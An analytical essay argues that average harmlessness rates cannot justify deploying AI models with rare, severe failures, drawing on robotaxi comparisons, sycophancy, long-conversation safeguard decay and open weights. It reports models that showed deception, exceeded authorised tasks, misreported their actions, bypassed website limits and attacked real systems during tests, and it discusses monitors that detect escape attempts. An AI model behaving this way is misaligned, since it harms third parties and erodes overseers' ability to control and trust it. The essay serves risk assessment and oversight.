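A car's weight and speed limit the harm one crash can do. A robotaxi might kill the people inside it and several others nearby. A language model that helps someone release a pathogen or a self-spreading computer virus could contribute to harm with no such limit. When severity varies this much, failures too rare to appear in a test can account for most of the harm. Suppose there are six levels of severity, each ten times as bad as the one below it and one-fifth as common. Each level contributes twice as much expected harm as the one below it, so the worst level contributes about half of the total. A test large enough to reveal only the three mildest levels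 would cover about 11% of the expected harm.

Developers can fairly object that this reasoning could forbid anything, since a textbook might also help someone make a weapon. The decision should depend on how much the model adds to what people could already do. Researchers estimate this with uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. These trials are much better evidence about this danger than a harmlessness rate. Amodei cites concerning results from biological uplift trials as a reason for Anthropic's strong safeguards.

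### People who look for the failure

Nobody gains much from making a Waymo pass a stopped school bus, and anyone who wanted to would have to be there in person. But people can benefit from making a language model fail, and they can do it from anywhere and tell others how.

Suppose ordinary users accidentally trigger a dangerous failure once in every 10 million conversations, or 100 times in a billion. Then someone posts the wording that causes it, and 2,000 people use it ten times each. The failure now happens about 20,000 times, 200 times as often, although the model hasn't changed and would score the same on the old test. The past rate measured only how often people triggered the failure by accident, so it can't predict how often they will trigger it once they know how.

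Deliberate misuse also changes which failures happen. Attackers will put the most effort into the failures that help most with fraud, hacking or weapons, and have little interest in getting a slightly rude answer. Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

Openness about known failures is harder for AI developers than for carmakers. Waymo can describe in a public recall report how its cars entered construction zones, and publishing that doesn't make the problem much worse. An AI developer that published the wording of a working attack would be giving it to attackers. It can share the details with independent evaluators instead, but then the public has to rely on the evaluators' judgement.

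### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change its instructions, add a filter or switch it off. It loses that control once it lets people download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying a downloadable model in 2025, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to Samaa TV.

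If a developer repairs a downloadable model, people who want to exploit the failure can keep the old version. The air bags of the 1990s similarly stayed in millions of older cars after engineers had improved the design. Car manufacturers could write to the owners, but a developer may not know who has copies of its model. Users can also remove the safeguards or retrain the model, so a harmlessness rate measured with the safeguards in place may not apply to the model they run.

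Releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it closely, and lets hospitals or companies use it without sending confidential data to anyone. But the developer can't repair copies that others have downloaded, so the argument for keeping a useful service running while fixing a fault doesn't apply to them. Before releasing weights, a developer therefore needs much stronger evidence about severe failures than it needs for a model it can withdraw the same day.

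### GPT-4o's good test results

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

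The numbers were misleading because people often like answers that agree with them, so a live comparison based on users' approval could favour a more sycophantic model. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and believes that they probably made the problem worse. Training and evaluation thus shared a bias, so collecting more ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

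By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version. The previous version had been available all along, so delaying the update would have done users little harm.

The failure was only suspected, since the testers were more worried about tone and had not identified sycophancy. OpenAI nevertheless changed its rules, committing to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when comparisons among users look good. In effect, a good average no longer justifies release in such cases.

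### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI described a clearer case of a known failure. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages.

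At the time, OpenAI faced a lawsuit in which a family alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to their teenager's suicide. OpenAI has since reported that a court coordinated several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

Long conversations trigger this failure, and a test of single messages can't reproduce them. Even if the safeguards don't weaken during a conversation, the risk grows with its length. If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 300 answers has a 26% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The chance is higher if the safeguards also weaken. People who rely on the model during a crisis may have longer conversations than other users, which would make the failure more common among the people it could harm most.

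A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-4o's failures to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency "rare". They may be rare as a share of all conversations, but that share doesn't measure how often the model failed people who showed those signs.

OpenAI kept ChatGPT running and worked on narrower measures. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and introduce parental controls within a month. In October, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations.

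Keeping the service running was defensible because a shutdown would also have removed help from people in distress. But a good average could not have justified leaving the safeguards for long conversations about suicide unchanged. OpenAI seems to have agreed, since it promised to strengthen them. The failure became less common, but 95% reliability still leaves up to one failure in 20 on the hardest conversations OpenAI tested.

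### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

In 2026, OpenAI made two decisions about its Astra models based on specific dangers. In August, it paused parts of its work on the first Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI justified the release by saying it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful use.

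OpenAI decided differently about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving it instead of releasing it in October as planned. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

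A model that misreports its own actions also makes every other measurement less trustworthy, because developers and users rely partly on those reports to find out what went wrong. This is a good reason to let a poor result on honest reporting outweigh many good results on other tests.

The decision was also easier than withdrawing a service. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and they waited weeks for an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

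### Claude's actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of problem behaviour that came up while Anthropic was testing Claude and using it internally. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said that the known cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

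Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's restriction of freeway driving, this removes the situation in which the failure occurs. Unlike Waymo's restriction, it makes testing less realistic, because a model may recognise that imitation websites are a test or behave differently on them. The suspension also did nothing about the same behaviour when customers use Claude on the live web.

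Anthropic considered these actions much less serious than the incidents it had disclosed that summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

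Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, and if all four incidents were among those, the rate would be one in 35,000. The situation-specific rate would instead divide the incidents by only the tests in which a model had been told to attack something and was connected to the internet by mistake. There may have been very few such tests, and Opus 4.7's four attacks suggest that the failure recurred readily under those conditions.

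Anthropic and its critics have also disagreed about what the failure was. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for telling Congress, in a letter it later partly retracted, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. In September, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models did nothing beyond the exercises they were given, did not conceal their actions and in some cases tried to stop the task. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. The configuration error was therefore the triggering condition, and correcting it would not remove the model's tendency to attack.

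### METR's review and growing capabilities

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues separately that known misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) will do little expected harm, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The report does not rely on a harmlessness rate, and its approach is much closer to Waymo's safety case than to Waymo's crash comparisons.

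In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

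The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

METR's reasoning matters for any developer that points to a good record. For one task, the chance of a catastrophe is roughly

chance of misbehaving × chance that the misbehaviour could cause a catastrophe × chance that the safeguards miss it

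Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 tasks and, without safeguards, only one in a million of those cases would lead to a catastrophe, because the model is rarely capable enough to cause one. Over a billion tasks, it would cause 0.1 catastrophes on average, so it would very probably cause none. If a later model misbehaves just as often but is capable enough in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, the average rises to 100.

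A software update doesn't make a Waymo heavier or many times faster, so the worst crash it can have stays about the same. A new language model, however, can be much more capable than the last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so METR could not publish it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, adds that the capabilities it covers are getting harder to measure.

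In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Risk can therefore be low today even when evaluators warn that the evidence for this may soon be out of date. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its analysis, that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

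### When the argument could succeed

A high harmlessness rate could help justify deploying a model with a known failure if several conditions were all met. One condition is that something limits how much harm the failure can do, such as the way people use the model. If a coding assistant has no internet access, works only on copies of files and has hourly backups, a tendency to delete the wrong file can destroy at most about an hour's work. For the most dangerous capabilities, developers argue that safeguards provide the limit, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But safeguards that fail 1 or 2% of the time make severe harm rarer without limiting how bad it can be.

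The developer also has to know how often people will encounter the triggering condition. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. Waymo has published less about how often its cars encounter school buses. To evaluate the failure in long conversations, outsiders would also need to know how many conversations about suicide run to hundreds of messages. For failures that people seek out, the developer has to estimate how many people will try once a method becomes public and how often they will succeed. Attack tests by outside experts help estimate the success rate, but they don't help much in estimating how many people will try.

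A model has to be compared with what people would use instead. An earlier model is often a realistic alternative when developers are deciding whether to replace it. But it is the wrong comparison when they are deciding whether to offer advice on a dangerous subject at all. For that decision, they need an uplift trial or a comparison with the help people can get elsewhere.

Even if the model were better than every alternative, the argument would fail if a restriction with few drawbacks were available. OpenAI later tested one for conversations in which risk builds up gradually, giving the model short safety summaries of relevant earlier context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. OpenAI could fairly reply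 that this method wasn't available in August 2025 because it still had to invent and test it, but a developer can use cruder measures in the meantime, such as moving a long conversation about suicide to a more reliable model. Amodei's point that biological safeguards are expensive is a better defence against demands for more restriction, though the cost has to be weighed against the severity of the harm they prevent.

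Finally, the developer needs monitoring that would reveal a change in the failure's frequency or severity. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). It also searched recent internal evaluations and found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. These are substantial improvements, but in its October review METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes another gap, an 11-month period when classifiers meant to catch bioweapons requests were off for contractors' exchanges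 with the models.

Even reliable monitoring can be slow to detect a rise in failures if it covers only a sample of conversations. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day, and a new way of triggering a known failure raises its frequency from one in a million conversations to one in 10,000. A developer that checks every conversation with a reliable detector would find about 100 cases on the first day. A developer that uses the same detector on a random 1,000 conversations a day would need about 30 days for a 95% chance of finding even one case, and the failure would have happened about 3,000 times by then.
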